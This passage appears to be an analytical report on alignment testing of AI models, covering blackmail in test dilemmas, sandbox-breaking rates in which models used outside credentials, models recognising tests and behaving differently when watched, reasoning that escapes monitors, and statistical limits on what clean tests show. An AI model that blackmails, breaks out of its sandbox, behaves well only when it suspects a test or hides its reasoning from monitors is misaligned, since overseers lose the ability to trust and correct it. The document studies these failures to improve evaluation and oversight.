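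The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour on the test but not on held-out audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This is the selection problem in practice, since the training made the test easier to pass and therefore less informative.

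Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on the expectations about AIs it learned in pretraining, often from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI was not called Claude. The researchers have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work at larger scales, and they don't expect the methods to prevent reward hacking where the training itself encourages it.

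Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report similar evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise short training procedures against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents searched for procedures that raised scores on public benchmarks, so some gain on those benchmarks was almost certain. But the best procedures also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in behavioural audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These procedures also did better than those devised by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The method can only be used on problems that researchers already know how to measure.

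Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, is more pessimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who set out to describe the techniques that had generalised unusually well and also reported one that hadn't. A developer can apparently find training data whose effects carry over to other contexts, but has to check each time.

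### Tests before release

Published tests show that successive Claude models improved greatly but still sometimes misbehaved. In one test, a model works in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and testers record whether it uses credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

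The drop from 39 to 3.3 per cent is far too large to be noise in any test of reasonable size. The drop from 3.3 to 3.1 could easily be chance. If each model had faced 1,000 independent scenarios, the difference between two equally good models would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A rate of 3.1 per cent is high for repeated use, because a model that faced 100 independent situations of this kind would have a 96 per cent chance of breaking out at least once. Such opportunities are rare in ordinary work, so the everyday rate should be much lower.

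Progress on one property doesn't imply progress on the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model with the 3.3 per cent rate, reports that as an agent the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations it had become safer on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations. A developer who updates a model therefore has to repeat all the tests, not only those that concern the change.

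Confidence based on such tests can be too high. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in nearly all contexts is very unlikely. It draws on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of the actual training, and alignment tests. If each independently made alignment five times as likely relative to misalignment, together they would multiply the odds of alignment by 625. But if all four would miss the same kind of misalignment, together they would provide little more evidence than one alone.

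### Models that suspect a test

One such shared weakness is that models can recognise tests. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests and always behaves well in those, but fails at a rate $f$ whenever it doesn't suspect a test. The observed failure rate is then $(1-a)f$, and $n$ tests without a failure show only that

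$$f < \frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1 per cent if the model recognises none of them and 1 per cent if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises 999 in 1,000, only about three tests count, which is too few to give a useful limit. Running more tests of the same kind helps little once $a$ is close to 1.

The relevant figure is the share of tests in which suspicion changes behaviour. Anthropic estimated something close to this for Mythos 5.2 by having an investigator with interpretability tools examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. If suspicion was the reason the model behaved well in all of those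 cases, 3,000 clean tests would give a limit of about 0.18 per cent, not much worse than the 0.1 per cent they would give if suspicion had no effect. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Suspicion could also make a model behave worse, for example if it decides that nothing in the scenario is real.

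Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming less useful for detecting suspicion. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

Developers can also gather evidence from real use, where the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. If a monitor catches half of all failures and finds none in a million independent uses, the failure rate is below about six in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation requires the monitor's detection rate, which developers usually estimate from staged failures, and they have to start counting uses again after each update to the model. In addition to the models' alignment, Anthropic's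 risk report relies on monitoring, sandboxes and human review of code changes to limit the harm from misalignment that the tests missed.
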